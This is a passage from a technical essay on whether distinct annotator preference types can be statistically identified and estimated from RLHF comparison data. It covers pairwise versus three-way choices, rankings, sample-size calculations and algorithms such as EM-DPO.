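The difference comes from the number of possible answer patterns. Seven repeats of one question give seven informative figures, whereas seven different questions have 128 possible patterns and give 127. Unlike the theorem for pooled comparisons between two logistic types, the result of Allman and colleagues still holds if the shares are fixed in advance, so it covers populations that split exactly 50/50. It also doesn't assume the logistic formula, since each type can have any rate on any question.

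As with pooled comparisons, having enough equations doesn't always guarantee a unique solution. Three types and four either-or questions give 15 figures for 14 unknowns, but Leo Goodman found that these figures can vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many populations fit. Five types and five questions give 31 figures for 29 unknowns, and *On the identifiability of binary Segre products* (Bocci and Chiantini, 2011) shows that the equations typically have exactly two solutions. It also proves that six questions are enough for five types, one fewer than in the table. For large surveys, *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors* (Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2013) brings the number of types that can be identified to within 0.03% of the limit set by counting equations, 2^n/(n + 1) types for n questions.

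*On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures* (2018) proves that 2k − 1 different questions always suffice if each one strongly separates the types, which roughly means that no two types answer it in the same way. It also proves that this threshold can't be lowered. The small numbers in the last column therefore depend on the types differing in varied ways across the questions. If every question tests whether people like detail, and each type answers at the same rates every time, a developer is in effect repeating one question and needs 2k − 1 answers.

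### When annotators see different prompts

The rule for different questions assumes that everyone answers the same set, but RLHF annotators usually see different prompts. Whether the prompts recur determines what the annotators need to have in common.

Suppose every annotator gets three prompts at random from a shared pool of 100, each with two responses. We can treat the prompt and the choice together as a single answer, such as "prompt 17, response A". There are 200 possible answers, and each type has its own distribution over them. With so many possible answers, a handful of types will normally have linearly independent distributions, and three answers per annotator are then enough to identify the types. No annotator has to see all 100 prompts, because the overlaps between annotators link the prompts together. But this requires many annotators, because the proof assumes that the analyst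 knows the answer rates for all 161,700 possible sets of three prompts.

If prompts never recur, the analyst needs a question that applies to every comparison, such as whether the annotator picked the longer response. When each annotator gets random pairs from the same source, their answers are independent, and their chance of picking the longer response depends only on their type. By the 2k − 1 rule, the analyst can then recover the share of each type and how often it picks the longer response. This doesn't reveal a type's whole utility function, and two types that pick the longer response equally often can't be told apart. To predict what a type would choose on a new prompt, the analyst still needs features with fixed coefficients, as in the previous section. But opposite tastes no longer cancel once the analyst knows which answers came from the same person.

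All these rules also require that people of the same type have the same tastes. If tastes vary continuously, n answers per person to a repeated either-or question reveal only the first n moments of the distribution of choice rates. An analyst who assumes a finite number of types will still find some that fit, and will tend to find more types as each person gives more answers.

Finally, the developer has to assign prompts separately for each answer, not in batches by topic. Suppose all annotators have the same preferences and pick the longer response 90% of the time on technical prompts but only 20% of the time on simple ones. If 60% of annotators receive only technical prompts and the rest receive only simple ones, the longer response wins a single comparison 62% of the time, both of two comparisons 50.2% of the time and all of three 44.1% of the time. These are the same figures as in the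 two-type example, so the analyst would mistake two kinds of prompt for two types of annotator. If every annotator instead gets a random mixture with 60% technical prompts, the longer response still wins a single comparison 62% of the time, but it wins both of two only 38.4% of the time, as it would with a single type.

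## Does ranking three or more responses solve the problem?

Adding a third response stops opposite tastes from cancelling out, even in pooled data. If the responses have measured features and people choose according to the logistic formula, having each person choose once among three responses is enough in principle to recover the distribution of tastes. Without measured features, each ranking must include at least 2k responses to guarantee recovery for every population of k types, although shorter rankings may be enough for most populations.

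### What the third response adds

Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, and people care only about length. In one population, 70% of annotators have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for the three answers, and 30% have the reverse. In another, 40% like short answers just as strongly and 60% are indifferent. These are the populations that pairs couldn't separate. Their top choices from all three answers are different:

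| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% prefer short, 30% prefer long | 61.2% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| 40% prefer short, 60% indifferent | 54.7% | 24.7% | 20.6% |

The medium answer is nobody's favourite in the first population, so people choose it only by mistake. Indifferent people choose it a third of the time.

The derivative method shows that this works more generally. Take a menu in which B and C have the same features and A has x more of some feature. A person with coefficient β chooses A with probability p = e^(βx)/(e^(βx) + 2). The first derivative of p with respect to the utility gap βx is p(1 − p), and the second is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). With two options, p is 1/2 when the gap is zero, so the last factor is zero and the second derivative vanishes. With three options, p is 1/3 and the second derivative is 1/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/27. The average over the population is then

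P(x) = 1/3 + 2E[β]·x/9 + E[β²]·x²/27 − E[β³]·x³/81 + …

The x² term, which was missing for pairs, gives the average of β², and therefore the variance of tastes. Intuitively, liking A can raise a person's chance of choosing it from 1/3 to almost 1, while disliking A can lower it only from 1/3 to almost 0, so equal numbers of fans and opponents no longer cancel out.

### The theorem for responses with features

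Chidambaram and colleagues bring this result into RLHF. After proving that pairs fail because opposite tastes cancel, they restate the theorem of Fox, Kim and colleagues for menus of three or more. Under mixed logit, the choice probabilities determine the density of β if four conditions hold:

- There are at least three responses on the menu.
- β is independent of the features of the responses a person sees.
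- The features of each response can take any value in some open set around zero.
- The average m_l of the l-th power of β's length is finite for every l, and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l is infinite.

The last condition, the Carleman condition, is the precise form of the earlier requirement that the moments don't grow too fast. The theorem requires only one top choice from each of infinitely many people, without full rankings or annotator labels.

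Two labelled pairs per annotator identify the taste distribution under the same conditions on tastes and features, provided that the feature differences in the two pairs vary separately. The paper's subtitle describes three-way preferences as a necessity, and according to its abstract, pairs are insufficient when each user gives finite data, but the proof covers only one pair per user. If each annotator compares two pairs, with feature differences x and x′, the probability of choosing the first response both times is the average of σ(βx)σ(βx′) over β. Differentiating once with respect to each difference gives E[β²]/16 at zero. Every other even moment can be recovered in the same way, because its order is the sum of two odd numbers and the odd derivatives of σ are nonzero at zero.

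Chidambaram and colleagues also consider many comparisons per user, and conclude that each user must make more comparisons as the number of features grows. That requirement applies to working out each individual's tastes. Recovering the distribution of tastes is easier, because the analyst can combine information from different people.

Their experiment tests three-way choices on simulated users. It uses 990 short phrases, each with a score of −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. One type of user, with a 30% share, has exactly the opposite tastes of another 30%, and the remaining 40% care about other traits. Each user gives one answer, and the researchers train a separate language model for each type they find. The table shows how often the best of these models predicts each type's preferences:

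| Training data | First opposite type | Second opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair per user | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice from three per user | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| True types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices help with the opposite types, but most of the gap to the models trained on the true types remains. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to cancellation, since a choice from three responses carries more information than a choice from two. A cruder method, which groups users by the text they chose, also improved by one or two points for each type.

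A third response can help even without features or the logistic formula. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues model each person's utilities as a draw from a joint normal distribution. They prove that choices from menus of three identify the averages and correlations that choices from pairs leave undetermined. The analyst first uses the choices to calculate how common each ranking of three responses is, by the subtraction we used earlier for firm rankings. But in this model, a correlation between two utilities could come from lasting tastes or from passing moods that affect both responses, so it doesn't by itself reveal types.

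### How many responses must people rank?

Without features, each type has a separate utility for every response. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, study full rankings of m responses by k types that each follow the Plackett–Luce model. They prove that some populations are not identified if m is at most 2k − 1. For two types, four responses are enough to identify every population. For more types, they prove generic identification when m is at least 6 and

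k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial.

| Responses ranked | Some populations fail with | Almost all are identified with |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 or more types | up to 2 types |
| 8 | 5 or more types | up to 6 types |
| 10 | 6 or more types | up to 24 types |
| 12 | 7 or more types | up to 120 types |

The failures come from populations in which everybody is indifferent among all the responses except one, A. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's position, so with m responses there are only m probabilities to match. If there are 2k such types, each with a different utility for A, and m is less than 2k, some mix of positive and negative weights makes the types' probabilities cancel. The types with positive weights form one population and those with negative weights form another, and both populations produce each ranking with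 the same probability. Zhao and colleagues show how to choose the weights so that each population has exactly k types.

The positive result uses Kruskal's theorem from the previous section. Under Plackett–Luce, a person's orderings of separate groups of responses are independent given the person's type. We can therefore split a ranking of eight responses into groups of three, three and two, and treat it as three answers from the same person. Each group of three has six possible orders and the pair has two. For k types, Kruskal's theorem requires these counts to total at least 2k + 2, and 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 is exactly enough for six types. Six responses split into three pairs, which identify two types, just as three labelled comparisons did. So a ranking helps partly because it is a set of labelled comparisons collected in one sitting.

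The gap between the two results matters for a well-known application, in which Claire Gormley and Brendan Murphy (2008) fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Zhao and colleagues point out that four types over five candidates are not strictly identified, and that their theorem on generic identification requires at least six candidates. Another set of blocs might therefore fit the votes equally well. The blocs may well be unique, since there are 119 independent ranking probabilities for only 19 unknowns, but neither result proves it.

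People don't always have to rank every response. Zhao and Xia prove that when there are at least four responses, two types can be identified from people's top three in order, from their top two in order combined with pairwise comparisons, or from single choices from menus of two, three and four. Different annotators can provide the different kinds of data, so a developer who already has pairs could add top-two rankings of the same responses. But if some people rank their top l₁ responses and others rank subsets of l₂ responses, some population of k types can't be identified whenever l₁ + l₂ ≤ 2k − 1.

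Full rankings can also reveal more than any set of top choices. In Fishburn's example, two populations choose in the same proportions from every menu, but their full rankings distinguish them. Top choices reveal more about Plackett–Luce types than about these populations, because the Plackett–Luce formula restricts how choice proportions from different menus can be related.

### Two types and menus of two or three

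Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018), in *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, study two logistic types that the analyst knows to be equally common. Pairwise comparisons can fail to separate such types. In the earlier example with weights of 4 and 1/4 for A and B, every pair splits evenly whether the people who like A also like B or dislike it. But when people choose among A, B and one of the other responses, that third response wins 39% of the time if the people who like A also like B, and 19% if they dislike B. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that menus of two and three responses always separate two equally common types.

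It matters which responses appear together. Suppose everyone is indifferent among all responses other than A and B. In one population, half the people like both A and B. In another, half like A and the other half like B. Unless a menu contains both A and B, people choose from it in the same proportions in both populations. Chierichetti and colleagues use this example to show that if an analyst fixes small menus in advance, the number needed grows with the square of the number of responses. If the analyst instead chooses each menu after seeing earlier results, the number needed grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

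Larger menus don't solve the earlier problem of matching types across prompts, because responses to different prompts never appear on the same menu.

When the two shares are known but unequal, Tang proves that choices from all menus identify almost every population with three or more responses. For three responses, the proof reduces the problem to a degree-four equation in one unknown, which has at most four solutions. The other choice probabilities almost always rule out all but one. If the shares are also unknown, three responses give five independent probabilities for five unknowns, which leaves no spare equation.

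Combining these results with the earlier theorem on pairs gives the following numbers for two types without features:

| Data | Responses that are enough | Populations identified |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5 | Almost all |
| Menus of two and three, equal shares | 3 | All |
| Menus of two and three, other known shares | 3 | Almost all |
| Full rankings | 4 | All |

### Why three can be enough when 2k − 1 is too few

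Although 2k − 1 is three for two types, Zhao and colleagues' negative result doesn't contradict the claim that three responses suffice, and an example from Chierichetti and colleagues shows why. Everyone in the example is indifferent among all responses except A. In the first population, two-thirds of people choose A over another response 31% of the time, and one-third do so 98% of the time. In the second, two-thirds choose A 80% of the time and one-third never do.

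| Menu | A wins in first population | A wins in second population |
|---|---|---|
| A and one other | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| A and two others | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| A and three others | 40.4% | 38.1% |

Full rankings of three responses don't distinguish these populations either. The difference would matter to a developer, because most people in the first population dislike A, while most in the second like it.

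But the example requires everyone to be exactly indifferent among the other responses, so such populations have measure zero. The example rules out strict identification from three responses, but it is compatible with Tang's proof of generic identification.

Unlike a generic result, the theorem for responses with features covers every taste distribution that meets its conditions, including these awkward cases, because the analyst can also see how choices change when a response's features change. Suppose A stands out for its humour, and the analyst can also offer a version with half as much. If utility is proportional to humour, all the utility gaps halve. On a menu with two other responses, the milder version wins 43% of the time in the first population and 33% in the second. (The people who never choose A still reject the milder version, since half of an infinitely negative gap is infinitely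 negative. A very large finite gap gives almost the same result.) Zhao and colleagues' model treats the milder version as a new response with unrelated utilities, so it can't use this evidence.

A developer who relies on "three is enough" therefore assumes that the features connect many different menus. If the features miss what people care about, the developer can't rely on that theorem.

### Can a model supply the missing responses?

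Li and colleagues try to overcome the 2k − 1 limit with MoPLEx, which lengthens each ranking with responses from a language model. In their simulation with three or four types, described earlier, assignments based on pairs were no more accurate than random ones, even with 100,000 examples, while longer rankings led to much higher accuracy.

That is useful evidence in favour of rankings, but it doesn't test the 2k − 1 limit directly. Longer rankings also make it easier to tell which type a person belongs to, so accuracy would rise with length even if identification were never a problem. In the earlier example of an analyst who already knows the three types, the share of people assigned correctly rises from 58% for pairs to 84% for rankings of three and 96% for rankings of four. The theorem also gives no reason to expect failure below 2k in a typical population, because the populations in its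 proof are exceptional.

For real text, Li and colleagues use UltraFeedback and PERSONA. In UltraFeedback, they treat four criteria as types: helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. They keep only examples on which the criteria give different rankings. From PERSONA, which has only pairs, they select 12 demographic profiles. They compare MoPLEx with three methods that fit several Bradley–Terry types to pairs:

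| | MoPLEx | Bradley–Terry mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, correct type | 70.9% | 26.6–27.2% |
| UltraFeedback, correct order of a pair | 75.0% | 57.7–60.6% |
| PERSONA, correct type | 57.1% | 18.3–19.6% |
| PERSONA, correct order of a pair | 76.4% | 49.6–53.2% |

The gains are large, but on UltraFeedback the added responses account for only a small part of them. Without those responses, the method orders 70.7% of pairs correctly. Adding them improves accuracy by 4.3 points, which is not much more than the standard deviation of almost three points between training runs.

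The 57% accuracy on PERSONA can't come from the choices alone. A pair has only two possible outcomes, so for any given pair a rule can predict at most two of the 12 profiles. If the profiles are equally common and judge the same pairs, the rule is right at most 2/12 of the time, or 17%. The prompts or responses must therefore contain information about the profile. This may be useful for personalization, but it isn't evidence that the method recovers types from preferences, and it conflicts with the assumption that tastes are independent of the features people see.

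A more basic problem is that nobody ranks the responses MoPLEx adds. The algorithm assumes that an untuned model's responses are probably worse, so it places them all below the originals. To check this, Li and colleagues scored the new responses with a model trained on each criterion. About 81% scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two. The assumption is therefore often right, but it is the same for every type, so it adds no information about how people differ.

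Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings restore identification if there are at least k added responses and each type gives them distinct utilities. But their proof is for data in which any response, original or added, can rank near the top. With four original and four added responses, there are 1,680 possible orderings of the top four places. MoPLEx always ranks the original four first, so its data contain only 24 of these orderings.

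The missing rankings matter. If two populations rank the original responses in the same way, and every type in both has an extremely low utility for the new responses, then the two populations will produce almost the same extended rankings, with the new responses nearly always at the bottom. Asking annotators to rank the new responses along with the old ones would provide the missing evidence.

### What rankings cost, and how they can mislead

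Longer rankings are more work for annotators. Ranking eight responses means reading all eight and making seven successive choices, and Zhao and Xia note that people often lack the information to rank everything. Annotators who choose a favourite carefully but order the rest at random will appear indifferent among those. Collecting only the top choice is safer, and it is enough for the theorem about responses with features.

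Choosing from three responses isn't obviously better than using two labelled pairs. An annotator reads three responses for the three-way choice and up to four for the pairs, and both methods can reveal opposite tastes. Three-way choices are most valuable when the data must be anonymous or each person answers only once.

The order of responses on the screen can also affect choices. If 20% of annotators always pick the first response shown, showing the responses in random order spreads their picks evenly across the responses, but the analyst will mistake these people for an indifferent type. Recording the order lets the analyst detect this, because the first position would win 47% of the time on menus of three instead of 33%.

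I think the most serious risk is that people don't choose as Plackett–Luce predicts, particularly when two responses are nearly the same. Chierichetti and colleagues give an example in which 60% of authors submit to a computer vision conference and 40% to a machine learning conference. If a second machine learning conference opens, it should mostly take papers from the first. A single logistic type can't produce this pattern, because a new option must reduce every existing share by the same fraction. Chierichetti and colleagues explain the pattern with two types of author.

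A single type could produce the same pattern in chatbot data. Suppose every annotator picks A over B 60% of the time, and the developer adds C, a light rewording of B. The logistic formula predicts that A's share will fall to 43%, but if the annotators treat B and C as the same answer, they will still pick A 60% of the time. A mix of logistic types can fit these results only if 60% of people always choose A and 40% never do. The analyst would therefore report two groups with firm preferences, even though everyone has the same mild preference.

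Near-copies also undo the benefit of the third response. When B and C have the same utility, the formula gives a probability of σ(t − log 2) for choosing A, where t is A's advantage over either one. The third response then works like the bonus in the section on features, except that it counts against A. If people treat the copies as one answer, this penalty disappears. They choose A with probability σ(t) as before, and opposite tastes cancel again. The short, medium and long answers are a better set because they really differ and the middle one especially attracts indifferent people.

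People may also rank responses by eliminating the worst first. Suppose there is only one type, which prefers A to B and A to C 80% of the time and is indifferent between B and C. If its members choose the best response first, A comes top in 67% of rankings. If they eliminate the worst first, with the same pairwise preferences, A comes top in 71%. An analyst who assumes that they chose the best first could fit these rankings perfectly with two equally common types, one that prefers A to each alternative 99% of the time and another that does so 61% of the time. Asking each annotator to repeat the task after a long enough gap would expose both this error and the one caused by near-copies, because it would show that the disagreement isn't lasting.

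## How many annotators and comparisons does estimation take?

Both numbers depend mainly on how far apart the types are. Suppose two equally common types have opposite tastes on one question, so the utility gap between A and B is δ for one type and −δ for the other. Pooled comparisons split 50/50, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so the developer asks each annotator the question twice. (Assume nobody remembers their first answer.) The table gives the number of annotators needed to detect the types, using a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and finds real types 80% of the time. The last column gives the number of answers needed to identify one person's type with 95% accuracy.

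| Utility gap δ | Each type picks its favourite | A person's two answers agree | Annotators to detect the types | Answers to sort one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 60.7% | 170 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 53.0% | 2,200 | about 45 |
| 0.25 | 56.2% | 50.8% | 33,000 | about 175 |

### Why small gaps are expensive

Each type picks its favourite with probability σ(δ) = 1/2 + h. A person's two answers then agree with probability (1/2 + h)² + (1/2 − h)² = 1/2 + 2h². Indifferent people would agree with themselves half the time, so the test has to detect the extra 2h². The logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so for small gaps h is about δ/4 and the extra agreement is about δ²/8.

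With n annotators, the standard error of the agreement rate is 1/(2√n). A 5% test with 80% power needs an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ²/8 equal to 2.8/(2√n) gives

n ≈ 125/δ⁴.

Halving the gap therefore multiplies the number of annotators by about 16. At δ = 1 the formula's estimate is too low, because the logistic curve has begun to flatten. Measuring the taste of a single type takes far fewer answers. If everyone had a gap of 0.25 in favour of A, about 500 single answers would be enough to show that they weren't indifferent, because the effect would be δ/4 instead of δ²/8.

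Asking each annotator more questions greatly reduces the total number of answers needed, because ten answers contain 45 pairs, whereas two contain only one. If each annotator answers ten questions that all test the same taste, about 800 annotators are enough at δ = 0.25, for a total of 8,000 answers instead of 66,000.

This seems to conflict with advice from Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), who study reward models that adapt to each user in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They bound the gap between a model's average error on the collected data and its average error over the whole population. With a fixed number of annotators, the bound never reaches zero, however many answers each one gives. With a fixed total number of answers, it is smallest when every answer comes from a different person. But the bound concerns only how accurately the data measure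 a given model's error, and a developer also has to find a model that separates the types. In the example with opposite tastes, collecting one answer per person would give a very representative sample but no information about the types.

Detecting that types exist doesn't require sorting people accurately. At δ = 0.25, two answers from each of 33,000 annotators are usually enough to detect types, but a guess at any one annotator's type from those two answers would be right only 56% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds that a person belongs to one type by e^δ, or about 2.7 when δ is 1. With two equally common types, the best guess is the type that matches most of the person's answers, and the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/δ².

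### Small groups and their shares

The covariance between a person's two answers is proportional to the product of the types' shares. The product is 0.25 for two equal types, 0.09 for a 90/10 split and 0.0099 for a 99/1 split. With gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, detecting the types takes 2,200 annotators for the equal split, about 16,000 for the 90/10 split and 1.2 million for the 99/1 split.

People who belong to a small type are also harder to classify. If two types have gaps of 1 and −1 and equal shares, a person who has chosen one answer three more times than the other has a 95% probability of belonging to the type that prefers it. If that type has a share of only 10%, the person must have chosen that answer six more times than the other to reach the same probability.

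Estimating the shares themselves takes even more data. Two answers per person don't determine them, as we saw earlier, so each annotator has to give a third. The information about the shares then comes from a quantity that shrinks with the cube of the gap, and the number of annotators grows as 1/δ⁶. With gaps of 0.5 and −0.5, it takes about 80,000 annotators to tell a 70/30 split from an even one. (An analyst who somehow knew that the gaps were equal and opposite could read the shares off the pooled percentage.)

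### When the usual rate is out of reach

Most statistical estimates improve at the √n rate, so four times as much data halves the error. Fisher information measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change with the quantity being estimated. When it is zero, no well-behaved estimator achieves the √n rate. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (Escanciano, 2016) calls a quantity irregularly identified if its Fisher information is zero but unlimited data would still reveal it.

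This matters for mixed logit, where tastes vary continuously. A developer might want to know what share of people like shorter answers, meaning those with a negative coefficient on length. *Irregular Identification of Structural Models with Nonparametric Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Escanciano, 2020) proves that such shares are irregularly identified if the analyst assumes nothing about the shape of the taste distribution. The same is true of quantiles, such as the median taste.

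To estimate at the √n rate the share of people whose coefficient is below zero, an analyst would need a rule that assigns a score to each possible observation. The scores would need a finite variance and would have to average 1 for people in that group and 0 for everyone else. No such rule exists, because choice probabilities change smoothly with the coefficient. People with coefficients of −0.01 and 0.01 make almost the same choices, so their average scores must be almost the same.

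In practice, similar tastes are hard to tell apart because they explain the data almost equally well. A common estimator lists many possible tastes, calculates the choices each would produce, and looks for the mix that best fits the data. Coefficients of 1 and 1.1 predict probabilities of 73% and 75% for the same pair of responses, so the estimator can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the fit. Escanciano's simulations of this method show little bias even with 100 people. The problem is variance, and the suggested remedy is to ignore combinations of tastes that the data barely distinguish.

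A short list of known possible tastes brings back the √n rate, provided the data are enough to distinguish them. Escanciano notes that existing results suggest this rate is generally lost again if the analyst also has to estimate the tastes. The power calculation shows why, since the number of annotators n grows as 1/δ⁴. Halving the smallest gap a developer can detect therefore takes 16 times as many annotators, instead of four times as many at the √n rate.

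### Guarantees for a fixed list of responses

Several papers prove that a particular method will recover the types given enough data. These guarantees help identify what affects the amount of data needed, but most contain unknown or very large constants, so they can't be used to decide how many annotators and comparisons to collect.

*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (Oh and Shah, 2014) assumes that each annotator compares a few pairs chosen at random from a larger set. The method first measures how often the same annotator gives each combination of answers to two or three different pairs. These frequencies give each type's share and choice probabilities, as in the earlier three-question example. The method then converts each type's choice probabilities into utilities.

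With k types and n responses, the number of annotators this takes is proportional to k^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ in favourable cases. Doubling the number of responses therefore multiplies the number of annotators by more than eight. A favourable case must meet these conditions:

- The types have similar shares and clearly different patterns of choice.
- The comparison graph is well connected, so that no group of responses hangs on by a few comparisons.
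- There are many more than k^3.5 responses, which is about 11 for two types and 280 for five.

Outside these cases, the bound also depends on the smallest share and on how distinct the types are, as measured by the smallest singular value of a matrix built from the covariances. This value scales with the square of the gap between two types, and the bound has its fifth power in the denominator. Halving the gap can therefore multiply the bound by 4⁵, or about 1,000, compared with 16 for the simple test. Estimating every utility is harder than detecting types, but part of the difference probably comes from a loose proof.

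In *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) first give each response a net score for each person: the number of comparisons it won minus the number it lost. With 20 responses, this replaces a mostly empty list of 190 possible comparisons with 20 scores. Combining the comparisons this way removes much of the noise but keeps people of different types about as far apart as before. The method then groups people with similar scores and fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group to estimate its utilities. Putting a few people in the wrong group changes these estimates only slightly.

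If the numbers of people and responses are similar, each person must make about k² comparisons, multiplied by a power of log n. Wu and colleagues calculate that their method needs far fewer comparisons in total than Oh and Shah's when there are many responses, because the total grows roughly in proportion to n instead of n³. However, each person must answer enough questions to be sorted by preference type.

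The guarantee also assumes that the types are equally large and that every type's utility for every response is an independent random draw. Such draws hardly ever produce types that agree on almost everything, which are the hard ones to tell apart. The constants are also very large. With two types and 1,000 people, the theorem guarantees that at most 14% of each type will end up in the wrong group, but only if there are at least 810 responses and everyone compares all 330,000 pairs. The method can work with far less data, but the guarantee doesn't cover those cases.

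### Sharing structure across annotators

For RLHF data with new responses to every prompt, the guarantees rely on features of the responses. If each response has 4,096 features, as a language model's embedding might, fitting 1,000 annotators separately means estimating about 4.1 million coefficients. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) assumes instead that everyone's utility depends on the same few combinations of features, and that people differ only in how they weigh them. With eight shared combinations, there are about 41,000 coefficients to estimate, 4,096 × 8 for the combinations and 1,000 × 8 for the people.

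Suppose N annotators give m answers each and there are s shared combinations. Leaving out constants, the square of the bound on how much a person loses from the errors in their estimated utility is

s × log(size of the model class)/(N × m) + (s + log N)/m.

The first term is the error from learning the shared combinations, which every answer in the dataset helps reduce. The second is the error from learning one person's weights, which only that person's own answers reduce. Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound proportional to √(s/m), so no method can avoid the second error, and recruiting more annotators can't make up for collecting too few answers from each.

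The constants I left out of the formula depend on the range of utilities. If utilities run from −2 to 2, one constant is already about 3,200, because someone who picks the same response almost every time reveals little about the size of the utility gap between the two responses. The collected comparisons must also cover the kinds of response the trained model will produce.

Another condition, diversity, requires people's weights to spread fairly evenly over all s dimensions. For a population of types, this means that there must be at least s types and that no dimension can matter only to a tiny group. If only 1% of annotators care about a trait, the other annotators' comparisons contain almost no information about how to measure it.

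Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, study this problem for groups that the developer already knows. When each group has its own reward model, the error depends on the number of comparisons from that group. When the groups' reward models share traits, they derive an error that depends only on the size of the whole dataset. As stated, this can't hold for every group, because a group that supplied no comparisons provides no evidence of how it weighs the traits. The second term in Park and colleagues' bound accounts for the error from estimating each group's weights.

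Their experiments suggest that sharing helps mainly when a group is small. In one, the majority wants short solutions to school mathematics problems and the minority wants detailed, Socratic ones. The table shows how well the trained model served the minority, on a scale where training with the true utilities scores 0.415:

| Minority share | Separate reward models | Shared traits |
|---|---|---|
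| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing does better up to 10% and worse from 15%, perhaps because the minority then has enough data of its own and the shared traits only constrain it. The score also drops from 0.239 to 0.137 with more minority data, which shouldn't happen, so the results probably vary between training runs by much more than the reported errors of 0.004 or less.

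*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allows more complicated reward models. It gives each user a small adjustment to a common model and makes all the adjustments share one component. Its guarantee holds up to a bias that depends on how diverse the users are. On a dataset of Reddit post summaries, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly with an 8-billion-parameter model, against 73.25% for the best earlier method. However, a method can predict choices well without recovering any types.

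### Fitting the types with EM-DPO

Most methods for finding types in RLHF data use some version of expectation–maximization (EM). Neither the annotators' types nor the models of each type's preferences are known at the start, so EM begins with a guess. It then alternates between training a model on each type's comparisons and using the models to work out who belongs to which type. In 2024, Chidambaram and colleagues introduced EM-DPO, which combines EM with direct preference optimization.

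The developer chooses the number of types and starts with one language model for each, all with equal shares. Each model implies a utility for every response, based on how much more likely the model is to write it than the original model was. These utilities give the probability of each of an annotator's choices under each type. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the annotator belongs to type k is

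γ_k = π_k × (probability of the annotator's choices under type k) / (the sum of the same product over all types).

Suppose the three types' current shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, and an annotator has made three choices. The first type's model gives these choices probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.06. The products for the other two types are 0.336 and 0.125. Multiplying each product by its type's share gives 0.036, 0.1008 and 0.0125. Dividing these by their sum gives the probabilities that the annotator belongs to each type, which are 24%, 68% and 8%.

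The algorithm then sets each type's new share to the average of that type's probability over all annotators. It trains each model on everybody's comparisons, weighted by these probabilities, so this annotator's choices count 0.24 towards the first model, 0.68 towards the second and 0.08 towards the third. It then recomputes the probabilities and repeats the process until the results barely change. The formula assumes that the prompts people receive don't depend on their type.

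Chidambaram and colleagues test EM-DPO on 200 simulated annotators, drawn at random from a population with three types in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. Each annotator compares ten pairs made from three possible responses. Each type has a different favourite response and is indifferent between the other two. The types' actual shares in the sample were 53.5%, 33.5% and 13%, and EM-DPO recovered these exactly.

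The test is about as easy as it could be, because the favourite's average advantage is 15 units of utility and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Annotators practically never choose against their favourite. Even their random choices between two other responses help identify their type. If someone who prefers the first response picks the second over the third, that rules out the third as their favourite. When each pair contains two different responses, an answer rules out any given wrong type with probability 1/2. After ten pairs, about 99.8% of annotators have given answers that fit only one type. By comparison, the opening example had a gap of 1 and only two types, and it took 11 answers to sort people with 95% accuracy.

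The simulation also shows a sampling error that better sorting can't remove. The algorithm found the sample's shares, but the largest group made up 53.5% of the sample and 60% of the population. With 200 annotators, the margin of error for that share is almost seven percentage points, even if the developer knows every annotator's type.

### Local optima

Each full round of EM either raises the likelihood (the probability of the observed choices under the current models and shares) or leaves it unchanged. But the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, where every small change worsens the fit even though a very different solution would fit better. With three types, for instance, EM may fit two models to different parts of the majority and only one to both minorities.

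It can also get stuck without reaching any optimum. If all the models start out identical, every annotator's choices are equally likely under each of them. The probabilities then equal the shares, and all the models receive the same weighted data, so they stay identical. The starting models have to differ, and the result may depend on how they differ.

One exception is *Users as Annotators* (2025), which applies EM to a model of user behaviour that has only one local optimum, so the algorithm finds the best solution from any starting point. But the starting point can matter even when everyone shares one utility function. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that annotators differ only in how reliably they choose the better response, and their guarantee still requires the algorithm to start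 close to the true values.

The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the solution with the highest likelihood. This takes a lot of compute when every run trains several language models. Starting from a rough grouping produced by a method like that of Wu and colleagues requires less compute.

Assigning each annotator entirely to the best-fitting type is a shortcut that can produce types that don't exist. Suppose everyone is indifferent and answers the same question three times by tossing a coin. Half the annotators will pick A at least twice, and on average this half picks it 75% of the time, while the rest pick it 25% of the time. An algorithm that makes such firm assignments will report these groups as two types with clear preferences, and adding annotators won't correct the error. If the algorithm instead gives each annotator a probability of belonging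 to each type, the best fit to a large sample is the true one, a single type that picks A half the time. The clustering method of Park and colleagues uses firm assignments, so it needs enough answers per person to make this error small.

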